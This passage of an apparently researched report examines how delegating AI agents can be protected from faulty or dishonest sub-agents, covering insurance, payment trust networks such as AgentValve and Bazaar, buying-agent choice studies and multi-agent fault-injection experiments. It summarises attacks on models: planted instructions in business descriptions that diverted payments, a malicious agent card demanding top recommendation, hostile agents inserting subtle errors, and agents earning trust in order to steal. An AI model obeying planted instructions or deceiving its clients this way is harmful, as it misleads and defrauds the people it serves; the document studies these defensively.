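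Shavell also argues that such requirements are usually unnecessary when a firm's victims are its own customers, because informed customers will pay less for a riskier service. The argument applies poorly to delegation between strangers, because the client rarely knows how risky the sub-agent is.

Insurers have begun to sell cover for AI agents. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a policy for small and medium-sized US businesses that use them. It covers a business's own losses and other people's claims when an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or is manipulated. The policy will be available from January 2027 and may also cover misdirected payments, according to the National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. The importer could buy such a policy for its assistant, and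 a research agent's owner could buy one to pay its clients' claims. Ordinary policies may not be enough, since more of them now contain exclusions for AI, according to *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026).

Insurance can also compensate clients for mistakes that deposits can't deter. Munich Re's aiSure covers losses when an AI system fails without malice, according to Gadget's *aiSure insures against AI errors*, and developers can use it to offer clients a guarantee. An unknown but competent research agent could use such a guarantee to win work without a long record. The insurance doesn't cover deliberate cheating, so a delegator would still need other protection against a dishonest owner.

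Some insurers try to check directly how much care their clients take. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that Armilla tests a model for weaknesses and examines the client's risk management before offering cover, and that it refuses to cover some uses, such as medical diagnosis. The start-up Harbor wants to go further by monitoring every agent a company runs, blocking bad actions and insuring the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Such checks would help a delegator even if it never made a claim, because it can't do them itself.

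But insurers still have little information for setting prices. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reports that insurers have few past claims involving AI agents, and that it can be unclear who is liable when an agent causes a loss. An insurer can't offer the right discount for a precaution without knowing how much it reduces losses.

### Making the owner pay

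Fining a sub-agent is pointless, so a penalty has to reach its owner. Courts already make employers pay for harm done by their employees, and sometimes make a main contractor pay for harm done by a small subcontractor. Shavell explains that this puts the wealth of the employer or main contractor at stake too. It also leads to more care if they can observe the work and insist on precautions. In the importer's chain, the research agent's owner could check the data agent's figures but would have less influence over its security.

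An owner can limit its liability by putting each agent in a separate company with little money. If the company behind the research agent has $1,000, a $100,000 claim costs the owner no more than $1,000 unless a court holds the owner liable for the company's debts. A delegator can protect itself better by asking for a deposit, proof of insurance or a guarantee from a wealthier parent company before it hands over the files.

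## Trust networks that cap what a client can lose

A deposit protects a client only if someone can prove that the sub-agent cheated, whereas a trust network limits the possible loss in advance. Each link in the network is capped at the amount one party will risk on another, and a payment goes through only if the links from payer to payee have enough unused capacity. A cheat can create as many identities as it likes, but the payments at risk at any moment can't exceed the capacity of the links that lead from honest agents into its group. This limit covers only payments, and it doesn't stop a cheat from earning new capacity through honest work and stealing again.

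### Counting the links into a cheat's group

Suppose two honest agents each have a link of capacity $10 to an agent that is secretly a cheat. The cheat creates four fake providers and connects itself to them with links of $1,000. Any payment from an honest agent to the cheat or its fakes has to pass through one of the two $10 links, so at most $20 can be at risk at once. The $1,000 links don't raise that limit, and neither would another thousand fakes. Mathematicians call the set of links between two such groups a cut.

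Flow-based reputation scores rely on the same argument, but only a payment network stops each fake from cheating a different client, because payments use up capacity. While a $10 payment through one link is outstanding, nobody else can use that link, so all the fakes must share the $20.

The argument works wherever the line between honest and dishonest agents falls, without anyone having to identify the dishonest ones. But the size of the bound depends on which agents are dishonest, so nobody knows it. A client can still add up the limits on its own outgoing links, and its payments at risk can't exceed that total.

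### References that pay out

*TrustDavis* (DeFigueiredo and Barr, 2005) proposed using such links as insurance. A $100 link is a "reference", a promise to pay up to $100 if the party being vouched for cheats. Suppose a buyer wants $150 of goods from a stranger and trusts a broker. The broker vouches for the seller up to $100 and for a carrier up to $50, and the carrier vouches for the seller up to $50. If the goods never arrive, the broker pays the buyer $100 and the carrier pays $50. If the carrier refuses, the broker owes that $50 too. The buyer loses money only if the broker, which it chose to trust, doesn't pay.

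An insurer that expects 5% of sales to fail has to charge more than 5%, since a run of bad luck could ruin it. The more of its fund it stakes on each sale, the more it must charge to keep the fund from shrinking in the long run. Under DeFigueiredo and Barr's formula, insuring the $150 order would cost at least $10 if the insurer staked half its fund each time, and at least $18 if it staked everything.

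A dishonest buyer could receive the goods, deny it and collect the insurance. In a revised version, each insurer therefore deals only with its neighbours in the network and limits its liability to the smaller of the amounts it would risk on the buyer's side and the seller's. This version still needs someone to find out who is lying. An honest member can lose no more than the money it has set aside to back its references. However, DeFigueiredo and Barr ran no simulations and didn't know whether these funds would grow quickly enough to support much trade.

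In *Trust Is Risk* (Thyfronitis Litos and Zindros, 2017), users express trust by putting bitcoins at risk in shared accounts that either party can empty.

### Links that come from past sales

Few people would want to write down how much they would risk on each acquaintance, so *Bazaar* (Post, Shah and Mislove, 2011) calculates these limits from past sales in an online marketplace. Two successful sales for $5 and $10 create a link of $15 between buyer and seller. Before each new purchase, the marketplace checks whether the network of links has enough capacity between buyer and seller to cover the price, and flags the purchase if it doesn't. It then puts that much capacity on hold until the buyer gives feedback, so a seller can't take hundreds of orders before the first complaints arrive.

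Bazaar was a response to cases such as an eBay user who opened 260 accounts, invented praise for them and stole over $717,000 from more than 5,000 people. Under Bazaar, praise between a cheat's own accounts is worthless, and the cheat's total fraud can't exceed the value of their successful trade with honest users.

To test Bazaar, Post and colleagues collected 90 days of feedback from five categories of eBay's UK site, covering about 8.9 million purchases. They built the network from 80% of the data and replayed the rest. Bazaar wrongly flagged 1.1% to 4.7% of good sales, depending on the category. But the replay included only users with at least five trades, so it gives little evidence about newcomers.

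The Bazaar study also estimated how much fraud the system would have prevented. For each seller, it calculated how far the value of sales with negative feedback exceeded the value of sales with positive feedback. Bazaar would have flagged this excess, which came to £164,792, or 36% of the total with negative feedback. The other 64% would have gone through because the sellers had enough sales with positive feedback to cover it. Some of the buyers who left negative feedback may have been disappointed but not defrauded.

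### How AgentValve handles a payment

*AgentValve*, which Jianting Zhang, Zhongtang Luo and Aniket Kate published in October 2026, adapts Bazaar to AI agents that pay each other on a blockchain. A smart contract records the links and controls which payments go through, with no marketplace operator. The safeguard is meant to hold even when ratings are as easy to fake as they are in the ERC-8004 registry.

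Suppose the coffee importer's assistant wants to buy $5 worth of shipping figures from a data agent it has never used. The assistant has a $20 link to a research agent, which has an $8 link to the data agent.

The assistant first gets a route from a "pathfinder", a program that searches the public record of links. The pathfinder doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the contract checks the route. A large payment can be split across several routes.

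The contract then confirms that each link has at least $5 free. In one indivisible step, it pays the data agent and reserves $5 on each link, which leaves $15 and $3 available. If another client then tries to send $5 through the second link, the contract rejects the request because only $3 is available.

Finally, the assistant gives feedback, which determines what happens to the reserved capacity.

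| Assistant's feedback | Reserved $5 on each link | New link from assistant to data agent |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Becomes available again | $5 |
| Neutral, or none by the deadline | Becomes available again | None |
| Negative | Disappears for good | None |

Negative feedback makes the next theft harder but doesn't return the assistant's $5, which a reference in TrustDavis would have covered. The research agent had no part in the purchase and loses no money, but its link to the data agent still shrinks to $3.

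### Two limits, with proofs

Zhang and colleagues prove that, at any moment, honest agents' exposure to dishonest ones is at most the total capacity of the links from the honest group to the dishonest group. Exposure means payments still awaiting feedback plus any further payments the contract would allow. Every such payment crosses from one group to the other at least once, so it reserves at least its own value on the links between them. The contract never reserves the same capacity twice, so the total reserved can't exceed the capacity of those links.

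The other proof concerns hostile buyers. Such a buyer could pay through honest agents' links and then give negative feedback, destroying capacity that honest clients need. To send anything through the honest network, though, it first needs a link into it, which it can get only by paying an honest agent and giving positive feedback. The contract also limits the number of links in a path. If that limit is *H*, then

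capacity destroyed between honest agents ≤ (*H* − 1) × amount paid to honest agents.

With paths of up to six links, hostile buyers that have paid honest agents $10 can destroy at most $50 of capacity. The attack may cost them less than $10, because they receive services for their money and a refund from an honest agent doesn't remove the link.

A buyer can also block capacity without destroying any, by repeatedly making a payment and then staying silent until the deadline. If the payee is an accomplice, the money comes back and the attack costs little more than transaction fees. Zhang and colleagues suggest shorter routes and limits on simultaneous payments, but leave a full solution to later work.

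### Ten thousand fake identities

For their tests, Zhang and colleagues built a network from payments between owners of registered agents on Ethereum from January to August 2026. It had 1,055 owners and 1,628 links. They treated every past payment as a purchase that satisfied the buyer, which is generous. They then marked five parts of the network as hostile and added as many as 10,000 fake identities to each.

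The payments at risk never exceeded the capacity of the links into the hostile part of the network, whether it contained one fake or 10,000. Under two simpler policies, which set limits from the total number or value of good reports, 10,000 fakes put 10,000 times as much at risk as one fake did. This gap is unsurprising, because the simpler policies allowed the same amount again for each new identity. The test confirms that the software behaves as the theorem predicts, but it doesn't measure how much fraud AgentValve would prevent among real agents.

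The limit on destroyed capacity also held. In an artificial network designed to be as vulnerable as possible, attackers reached the limit exactly, destroying $15 for every $1 they had paid when paths could have 16 links. In the Ethereum network, they destroyed an average of at most $3.60 for every $1. But even small losses could be serious there, because many payments depended on a few links. Removing the most important link cut off 12% of the pairs of owners that could otherwise have paid each other, and removing the top 81 cut off 66%. An artificial network with 2,048 agents and six links per agent lost under 2% of its pairs when the researchers removed 5% of its links.

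If the client already has a large enough direct link to the sub-agent, approving a payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21 on Ethereum, roughly three times as much as an ordinary transfer. This is the common case, as 87% of payments in the Ethereum data were between parties that had traded before. A payment along one path of eight links would cost about $0.11 to $0.56, and feedback adds between one and seven cents. These fees are bearable for the $5 shipping figures, but approving a typical one-cent x402 payment would cost at least four times as much as the payment itself.

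### Earning trust in order to steal

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their bound describes the risk at one moment, not the total fraud over time. A cheat can gain capacity through honest work, because every satisfied client creates a new link to it. If it steals and the client reports the theft, it loses that capacity but can gain more in the same way.

In the earlier example, a data agent does 98 honest jobs at $5 each and then takes $500 in advance. Its near-perfect Beta score would not have limited that payment. If the agent had joined AgentValve by paying $5 for a first link of $5, and its satisfied clients had since added $490, the links to it would total $495. The contract would then refuse the $500 payment, but it might allow one of $495 if the victim were well enough connected to the agent's earlier clients.

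If clients report every theft, the same accounting also limits total theft over time. A cheat's group can't steal more than the capacity of the links it started with, plus the fees it paid for new ones, plus the value of its honest work, so in the long run it could steal up to half of what clients pay it. If a quarter of the price of honest work is profit, an agent that does $200 of honest work earns $50, while a cheat that does $100 of honest work and steals another $100 earns $125. AgentValve therefore limits losses but doesn't make honesty more profitable than cheating. Bazaar's limit is even looser because its links work in both directions, so a cheat can gain capacity just by buying from honest sellers.

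Estevez (2026), in *Unsecured Lending via Delegated Underwriting*, shows what it would take to remove the profit from building up trust in order to cheat. In this design for loans between anonymous users, a new borrower needs a sponsor who hands over part of their own credit limit. If the borrower defaults, the loss falls first on the credit the borrower has earned and then on the chain of sponsors above. Each repayment raises the borrower's limit, and Estevez proves that a borrower can't gain by repaying one loan in order to default on a larger one, as long as the increase is no more than the fee paid on the repaid loan. Under a similar rule in AgentValve, the data agent would have to pay $490 in fees, everything it made from its 98 jobs, to earn $490 of capacity, and few honest agents could afford to build up trust that way.

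Unreported theft is a worse problem because it breaks even the bound on losses over time. If the client hasn't noticed the theft by the deadline, the contract treats its silence as neutral feedback and restores the capacity, so the cheat can use the same link again. With a credence service, the client may even reward bad work. If the importer praises a careless $40 briefing, its link to the careless agent grows by $40. A later deadline would give clients more time to notice, but it would also tie up capacity for longer after every payment that gets no feedback.

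The guarantee also holds only if the "TrustRoots", the agents from which the network starts, are honest, as Zhang and colleagues assume. A dishonest root could build links of any size to its own fake providers by paying and praising them. New clients make their first payment through a root without needing a link to it, so if that root were dishonest, nothing would cap what they could lose. Estevez's lending scheme likewise assumes a set of reliable accounts at the start, and neither design includes a way to find such trustworthy starting members.

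### Harm that the links don't count

When the importer's assistant buys the figures for $5, AgentValve reserves $5, whatever else the assistant hands over. If the assistant also sends the supplier's confidential offer and the data agent sells it to a competitor, the loss could be thousands of dollars, but the contract would still count it as $5. The contract also ignores losses from acting on bad advice, and it doesn't limit what a sub-agent with access to the importer's mailbox can delete.

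Demanding enough capacity to cover the worst case of such harm wouldn't work in practice, because a single leak might cost $100,000 and half the links in the Ethereum network had a capacity of about $12 or less. Reserving the capacity also wouldn't compensate the victim. To limit these losses, the importer needs narrow permissions like those in Google DeepMind's proposal, and it shouldn't send data that the job doesn't require.

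### What tight caps cost honest agents

A new provider has no satisfied clients and so no links. In AgentValve, it can buy its first link from a root that has budget left, by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the link's capacity. A new research agent that sells $40 briefings would have to pay $40 before its first sale. If it makes $10 on each briefing, it needs four sales to earn that back. But the fee makes fake identities expensive, because a cheat pays as much for its first link as it can steal through it at one time.

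Bazaar burdens newcomers less. They can ask friends to vouch for them, which puts the friends' own links at risk, or place money in escrow and get it back later if they haven't cheated. Escrow deters reported theft about as well as AgentValve's fee does, since a cheat forfeits the money. TrustDavis similarly lets newcomers leave a deposit with an established member, who then vouches for them.

Established agents would also have many payments blocked. In the Ethereum network, fewer than 2% of possible pairs had any path between them. Zhang and colleagues tried 100 payments of up to about $12 between connected pairs. Of these payments, 44 were too large for all the links together to carry. When each payment could use only one path of at most two links, 13 went through. With up to eight paths of ten links each, 50 did. But allowing longer paths also raises the amount of capacity hostile buyers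 can destroy, from the amount they have paid to as much as nine times that.

A larger and denser network would block fewer payments. In an artificial network with 8,192 agents and six links each, every test payment went through under the looser limits. *Liquidity in Credit Networks* (2010) shows theoretically that, in several standard kinds of network, the share of failed payments falls towards zero as the network grows, becomes denser or gains capacity. That result assumes that any two members pay each other equally often, but in a market for agents the money flows mainly from clients to providers, and much of it may go to a few popular providers. When Zhang and colleagues sent 1,600 payments at a time through a 2,048-agent network and concentrated them on the same links, only 37% succeeded, even though clients could retry by a new route.

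Caps are also a poor guide to which provider is best. Ramji and colleagues tested a rating equal to the plain maximum flow from buyer to provider, alongside the more elaborate methods in Anduin. The maximum-flow rating left several providers tied for 78% of buyers, and it ranked the buyer's next choice of provider first at most 5.4% of the time. The importer's assistant might learn from a trust network that it can risk $5 on any of six data agents, without learning which of them has accurate figures.

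## How well buying agents choose among rival providers

Even with its losses capped, the coffee importer's assistant has to pick a provider. A market disciplines providers only if buyers pick the good ones. In a simulated market that Microsoft built in 2025, buying agents mostly accepted whichever offer arrived first. Newer models are better at comparing options in a list, but there is little evidence that they wait for a better offer.

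### A market with 300 sellers

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) used language models as both the customers and the businesses in a market. The larger version had 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. The businesses were restaurants in some runs and contractors in others. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as live music. A customer agent could search for businesses, question them, receive proposals and pay. It learned about prices and extras mostly by asking the businesses.

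The customer's gain from a purchase was

*value of a complete order* − *price paid*,

where the value was twice the average price of the items. An incomplete order was worth nothing. Suppose a customer wants a dish that costs $11 on average, at a restaurant with live music. Paying $10 at a suitable restaurant brings a gain of $12, while paying $9 at one without music brings a loss of $9. Bansal and colleagues added up these gains to measure consumer welfare.

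This market was easier than the market for coffee briefings, because a customer agent could find out everything that mattered before it paid.

### Good choices from three options, worse ones from a hundred

When ideal search gave each customer agent the three businesses that best matched its request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. Two small open models also did well. GPT-OSS-20B beat GPT-4o in the restaurant market, and Qwen3-4B nearly matched GPT-4o in the contractor market. Qwen3-14B did badly under any kind of search because it often stopped before paying or bought repeatedly without comparing sellers.

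When agents used ordinary search, writing their own queries and receiving results in pages of ten, welfare fell, especially for the open models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 still did better than a simple rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right items and ignoring the extras.

Buying agents did worse when their searches returned more businesses. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, welfare in the restaurant market fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4 (from 1,800 units to 600, according to Microsoft). GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result probably understates what it could do. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but models that contacted more businesses didn't choose better. Bansal and colleagues suspect that long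 lists led agents to talk to unsuitable businesses, some of which then made early offers.

### The first offer usually wins

Early offers had an advantage because customer agents seldom waited for others. Across the models, they accepted the first proposal 60 to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the business that replied first. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some conditions. The bias was weakest for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%, a 4.5-fold advantage.

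The order of search results had much less effect. When three identical businesses appeared in one list, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each one about equally often. These models could compare options they saw together, but they didn't wait for offers that hadn't arrived.

The 10- to 30-fold figure measures the effect of speed, not how often a worse offer beat a better one. A customer loses nothing by taking the first of three equally good offers, but does lose out if a later offer would have been better. Bansal and colleagues don't isolate how much welfare the agents lost that way.

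### What haste does to reputation and auctions

Even an accurate reputation score has little effect on a provider if buyers go by speed. Suppose a buyer gives a share *h* of its jobs to whoever replies first and the rest to the agent with the best record. A cheat with a ruined record can still win the jobs that depend on speed, so the condition for honest work changes from *g* < *p* × *L* to

*g* < *p* × (1 − *h*) × *L*,

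where *L* is what the cheat would lose if every buyer went by reputation. If buyers give 90% of jobs to the first to reply, the *L* needed to keep the research agent from using a cheap model rises from $120 to $1,200. Careless agents may even have an advantage, since an agent that bids on everything can answer sooner than one that first checks whether it can do the job.

An auction also loses its benefits if the delegator accepts the first bid it receives. Under Porter and colleagues' payment rule, the delegator gains nothing when there is only one bidder, just as when bidders collude. If the less reliable agent bids first, the delegator also hires the wrong one.

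Limits on losses work even when the buying agent chooses badly. If the assistant hired the first data agent to reply, AgentValve would still cap the payment, though the figures might be useless.

### False claims and planted instructions

Bansal and colleagues also let businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. They compared an honest description with five tactics: false credentials, invented popularity and reviews, frightening claims about competitors, and two kinds of planted instructions. In the milder kind, the business instructed customer agents to choose it, and in the stronger kind, it disguised the instructions as an emergency warning against its rivals.

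Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted manipulation almost completely. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most tactics, though the stronger planted instructions sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o and the two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable, and planted instructions often diverted all their payments to the manipulator. False credentials and invented popularity also worked well on the open models.

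### Choosing a sub-agent by its own description

Delegators commonly choose sub-agents by reading the descriptions their owners write. *Knowledge Base-Aware Orchestration* (2025) says that agent software from Google and Amazon Web Services uses this method, and warns that vague or overlapping descriptions lead delegators to send tasks to the wrong agent.

Honest descriptions are also a weak guide. Wu, Mammadli and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSearchBench*, collected nearly 10,000 agents from public platforms and ran some of them on 2,952 specific tasks. On average, about 38% of the top five agents found by the best description-based search method could do the task. For broadly stated goals, the best figure was 23%. The true shares could be somewhat higher, because the researchers tried only 20 agents on each task.

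Some descriptions are also written to influence the reader. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, checked 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid A2A agent cards. They judged 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card included the claim that its agent "should be the top recommendation" for certain requests. They judged only the text, so a card that looked harmless could still belong to a dishonest agent. A2A lets owners sign their cards, but a signature proves only who published the card and that nobody has altered it.

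Plain advertising can strongly affect which tool a model chooses. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, had GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini choose between pairs of software tools. Adding four kinds of empty praise to a tool's description made the models choose it about 43 percentage points more often. A specific, checkable claim helped no more than a single superlative. When one tool's numerical limit was too low for the task, praise raised the share of trials in which nano chose it from 16% to 51%. But praise never made either model choose a tool that covered the wrong region or language. The models were choosing tools rather than agents, but choosing an agent from the description on its agent card is much the same problem.

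A sub-agent's label can affect whether a delegator uses it. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave delegators, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, four sub-agents, one of which had a harmful goal. Delegators obtained the harmful sub-agent's answer in 26% of tasks when labels truthfully stated whether each sub-agent belonged to the delegator's own model family, and in 75% when the labels were reversed. In the worked examples, the set of models behind the labels also changed, so the labels may not explain the whole increase.

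### What newer models do better

Buying agents have made the clearest progress in comparing listed options. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between real New York hotels. Five small models chose the first hotel 88 to 100% of the time, regardless of its features. The other 23 responded to the hotels' features, and more capable models generally did so more consistently.

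The models chose differently from the same options. GPT-5.4's choices cost $247 a night on average, and Phi-4 Mini's cost $393. Neither model is necessarily choosing badly, but the quality a provider must offer to win business depends partly on which model is buying.

List order can still decide which of two equally good tools an agent picks. In Wang's study, GPT-5.4 nano and mini picked the first of two identical tools about 86% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually preferred the second. For nano, the effect disappeared when one tool plainly covered the wrong region or language. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) also found that AI shoppers strongly favoured options shown early.

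None of these studies repeats Microsoft's test with offers that arrive one after another, but related experiments suggest that newer models still settle too quickly. In *PrefBench* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6 Plus acted as sellers who didn't know how much the buyer would pay. Each made a deal in the first round of at least 98% of 7,500 negotiations, despite an instruction not to aim only for immediate acceptance. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found a similar advantage for the side that made the first offer in simulated trading. Traders on the other side almost always responded with the worst price they were allowed to accept, which left them no profit.

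### Repairs

The obvious fix is to have a program collect offers until a deadline, as the Contract Net did in 1980, and then show them to the model together in random order. Bansal and colleagues didn't test this, but their results suggest it would help, since the stronger models showed little bias when they saw options in one list. The deadline has to be long enough for careful bidders to reply, and the list should be short because some models did badly with a hundred results.

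A delegator could also choose by a fixed rule. In *PrefBench*, a simple rule for lowering the price step by step earned far more than the three language models. For hiring, the rule might be to choose the cheapest agent whose record meets a minimum standard. But a rule needs reliable data to work well. In Prakash's simulation, always choosing the agent with the highest claimed quality did worse than choosing at random.

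Marketplaces can change what the model reads. When Wang replaced prose descriptions with separate fields for each capability and removed the praise, nano chose the tool with a sufficient numerical limit 88% of the time, up from 49%, but separate fields don't help if a provider enters false numbers. In an exploratory test, labelling the promoted option "Sponsored" reduced how often four of five models chose it by 26 to 34 percentage points. A general warning about commercial partners in the same test affected only Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 12 points.

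Hiding brand labels may help too. Mao and colleagues tested this with one model, MiniMax-M3, in three agent programs. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measures of performance and safety, though harm at the end of the task rose slightly in two programs. Proving that the labels were genuine increased that harm in all three. Verification seems to have made a familiar brand more persuasive here, although it can also help a delegator find an agent's record or pursue its owner.

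A delegator could have another model screen the descriptions. On the real agent cards, GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues judged suspicious or malicious, and wrongly flagged 14 of the 282 harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged nearly half of the harmless cards, so screening with it would exclude many honest agents.

Giving candidates trial tasks before hiring has only a small measured benefit. When Wu and colleagues added the results of short trials to four ranking methods, the quality of the top five rose by at most 1.6%, and it fell by 2.7% for the method that used GPT-5.2. Trials were more informative when the candidates' answers differed a lot, so better trial tasks might help more.

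### Agents that traded for real people

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees in December 2025. Each employee had a $100 budget and couldn't intervene once trading began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants were broadly satisfied, though one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one the user already had.

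Anthropic also ran three copies of the market for comparison. In two, it randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference.

People represented by Haiku didn't notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals as fair as Opus users did, and of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred the results of their Haiku run. The importer might likewise keep using an assistant that always takes the first offer, because the importer never sees the offers that would have come later. Anthropic didn't make the market adversarial, and the traders were colleagues who exchanged the goods in person, so the trial gives little evidence about whether the agents could have avoided dishonest sellers.

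## Teams with a faulty or hostile sub-agent

If the coffee importer's assistant chooses badly, a faulty or hostile agent joins a working team. Since 2024, researchers have deliberately put such agents into teams. In one coding team, a single bad agent cut the score by more than 40%, and adding checks recovered nearly all of the loss. Rating agents on their past work has improved results by a few percentage points in most tests. These ratings help much less against an agent that earns a good record and then turns hostile, or one that someone hijacks.

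### One bad programmer

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put one faulty agent at a time into six existing systems that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The tasks were 164 programming problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 sentences to translate and 80 pairs of chatbot answers to compare.

They introduced faults either by rewriting an agent's instructions so that it did its usual job but added errors that were hard to notice, or by leaving the agent unchanged and replacing a fifth of the lines in its messages with wrong ones. The other agents weren't told about the fault.

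| Structure | How agents communicate | Average loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Each passes its work to the next | 23.7% |
| Flat | All discuss the task with each other | 10.5% |
| Hierarchical | One directs or judges others, who also talk to each other | 5.5% |

The importer's chain is linear, with a data agent supplying a research agent that supplies the assistant. Huang and colleagues think hierarchical teams did best because the agent at the top could compare several answers to the same question.

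The gap between team structures may be smaller than it looks, because one linear and one flat system attempted only the programming task, where faults caused the largest losses (22.6%, against 4.7% for translation). The paper's conclusion also gives larger losses for hierarchical teams, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two kinds of fault.

Using a more capable model didn't make teams safer. Rewriting an agent's instructions so that it would make subtle errors lowered performance by 11.4% in GPT-3.5 teams and 18.2% in GPT-4o teams. The drop was larger with GPT-4o because it was better at following those instructions, while GPT-3.5 often stopped following them.

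Huang and colleagues then tried two added checks: a "Challenger" instruction for every agent to question the work it received, and an "Inspector", an extra agent that read and corrected all messages. The table shows the share of programming problems that a three-agent linear team solved.

| | No added checks | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 76.2% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
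| Rewritten instructions | 43.3% | 70.7% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| Altered messages | 40.9% | 72.0% | 67.7% | 73.8% |

Together, the checks recovered 96% of the loss caused by the rewritten instructions, without using any record of the agents' past behavior. But the Inspector was honest, and a delegator that hires its inspector from the same market can't assume that. A false comment saying that a bug had been fixed could also get agents to accept wrong code in all six systems.

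### The agent in the middle

Huang and colleagues never made the top agent faulty in the hierarchical teams. When they moved the fault to agents that assign tasks in two of the other systems, coding scores fell further, from 29.3 to 25.3 in one and from 26.8 to 22.0 in the other.

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, directly tested how a hostile agent's position in a team affects its influence, using newer models including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. Six agents discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds, and one of them had instructions to defend a wrong answer throughout. On questions the team got right without the hostile agent, it talked honest agents out of a correct answer 65% of the time when it was at the centre of a star, where all messages pass through one agent. The rate was 33% in a fully connected team and 24% when the hostile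 agent was at the edge of a star.

Their mathematical model explains the pattern. Suppose each honest agent's final opinion gives weight ψ to what it hears from others and the rest to its own first view, while the attacker never changes its mind. From the centre of a star with *N* agents, the attacker's share of the team's average opinion is

1/*N* + (*N* − 1)/*N* × ψ.

If ψ is 0.6, the attacker's share is 67% in a team of six and 60% in a team of 100, because the other agents hear only from the attacker. In a fully connected team whose members listen to each other equally, the share falls from 36% to 2.5%. Hiring more honest agents therefore dilutes an attacker's influence unless the attacker is at the centre. The importer's assistant would do better to collect answers itself than to hire a stranger to coordinate the work.

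A central agent is also a weak point when messages go missing. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) tested communication faults on 100 tasks in five fields. In one field, when messages at one stage never arrived, flat teams still succeeded at least 94% of the time, while sequential and hierarchical teams always failed. Across the faults compared, switching to a flat team fixed 19 to 27% of the failures, and switching to another model fixed less than 5%. *ResMAS* (2026) likewise found that teams withstand random failures better when they have more agents and more links. A hierarchy can filter out wrong answers if its top agent is honest, but the team suffers more when that agent fails or a message doesn't reach it.

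### Confident liars

A flat team needs some way to weigh its members' answers. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reported that language-model teams working on school maths kept their consensus even when six of seven members were malicious.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* that a single adversary could sharply reduce a team's accuracy. They tested a method that gives more weight to agents that report high confidence. Four GPT-5 agents and two GPT-4o agents answered 30 commonsense questions alongside one adversary, which always claimed to be completely sure. When every agent could talk to every other, average accuracy fell from 69% to 14% over the discussion.

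In their alternative, each agent uses its own model to score the answers it receives. It discards up to *F* of the answers that score below its own, starting with the worst, and uses the rest to revise its answer. With this method, average accuracy stayed at 69.5%.

Lee and colleagues also prove that every answer an agent keeps will score at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. The proof assumes that no reliable agent is linked to more than *F* bad ones and that the network has enough well-placed links. But each agent does its own scoring, so a wrong answer that it finds persuasive will pass the filter. The delegator also has to choose *F* in advance. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the number of bad agents may grow during the work as a compromise spreads from one agent to another.

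### Picking agents by their record

None of these methods remembers who gave bad answers last time. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DRF*, built a filter that does. A core agent picks workers from a pool, and the workers rate each other's solutions. Each worker starts with a reputation, *r*, of 0.5. If its weighted rating, *w*, reaches the threshold for the task, its reputation becomes

*r* + 0.1 × *w* × (1 − *r*),

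and otherwise it becomes

*r* − 0.1 × *w* × *r*.

If ratings run from 0 to 1, a rating of 0.9 raises a newcomer's reputation to 0.545, and a failing rating of 0.5 lowers it to 0.475. The penalty formula seems to contain a mistake, since Lou and colleagues write that worse work should bring a larger penalty, but a rating of 0.1 lowers the reputation only to 0.495. When choosing workers, the core agent weighs reputation against price and gives some preference to workers it has rarely tried.

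They tested the filter on pools of 6, 12 and 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-R1. In each pool, 30% of the agents had instructions to give mostly wrong answers, 30% to give excellent ones and the rest to give mediocre ones. The strongest rival system, DyLAN, also has agents rate each other but can't exclude poor performers from later tasks.

| Agents in the pool | Programming: DyLAN | Programming: DRF | Logic puzzles: DyLAN | Logic puzzles: DRF |
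|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 80.2% | 84.3% | 62.5% | 64.6% |
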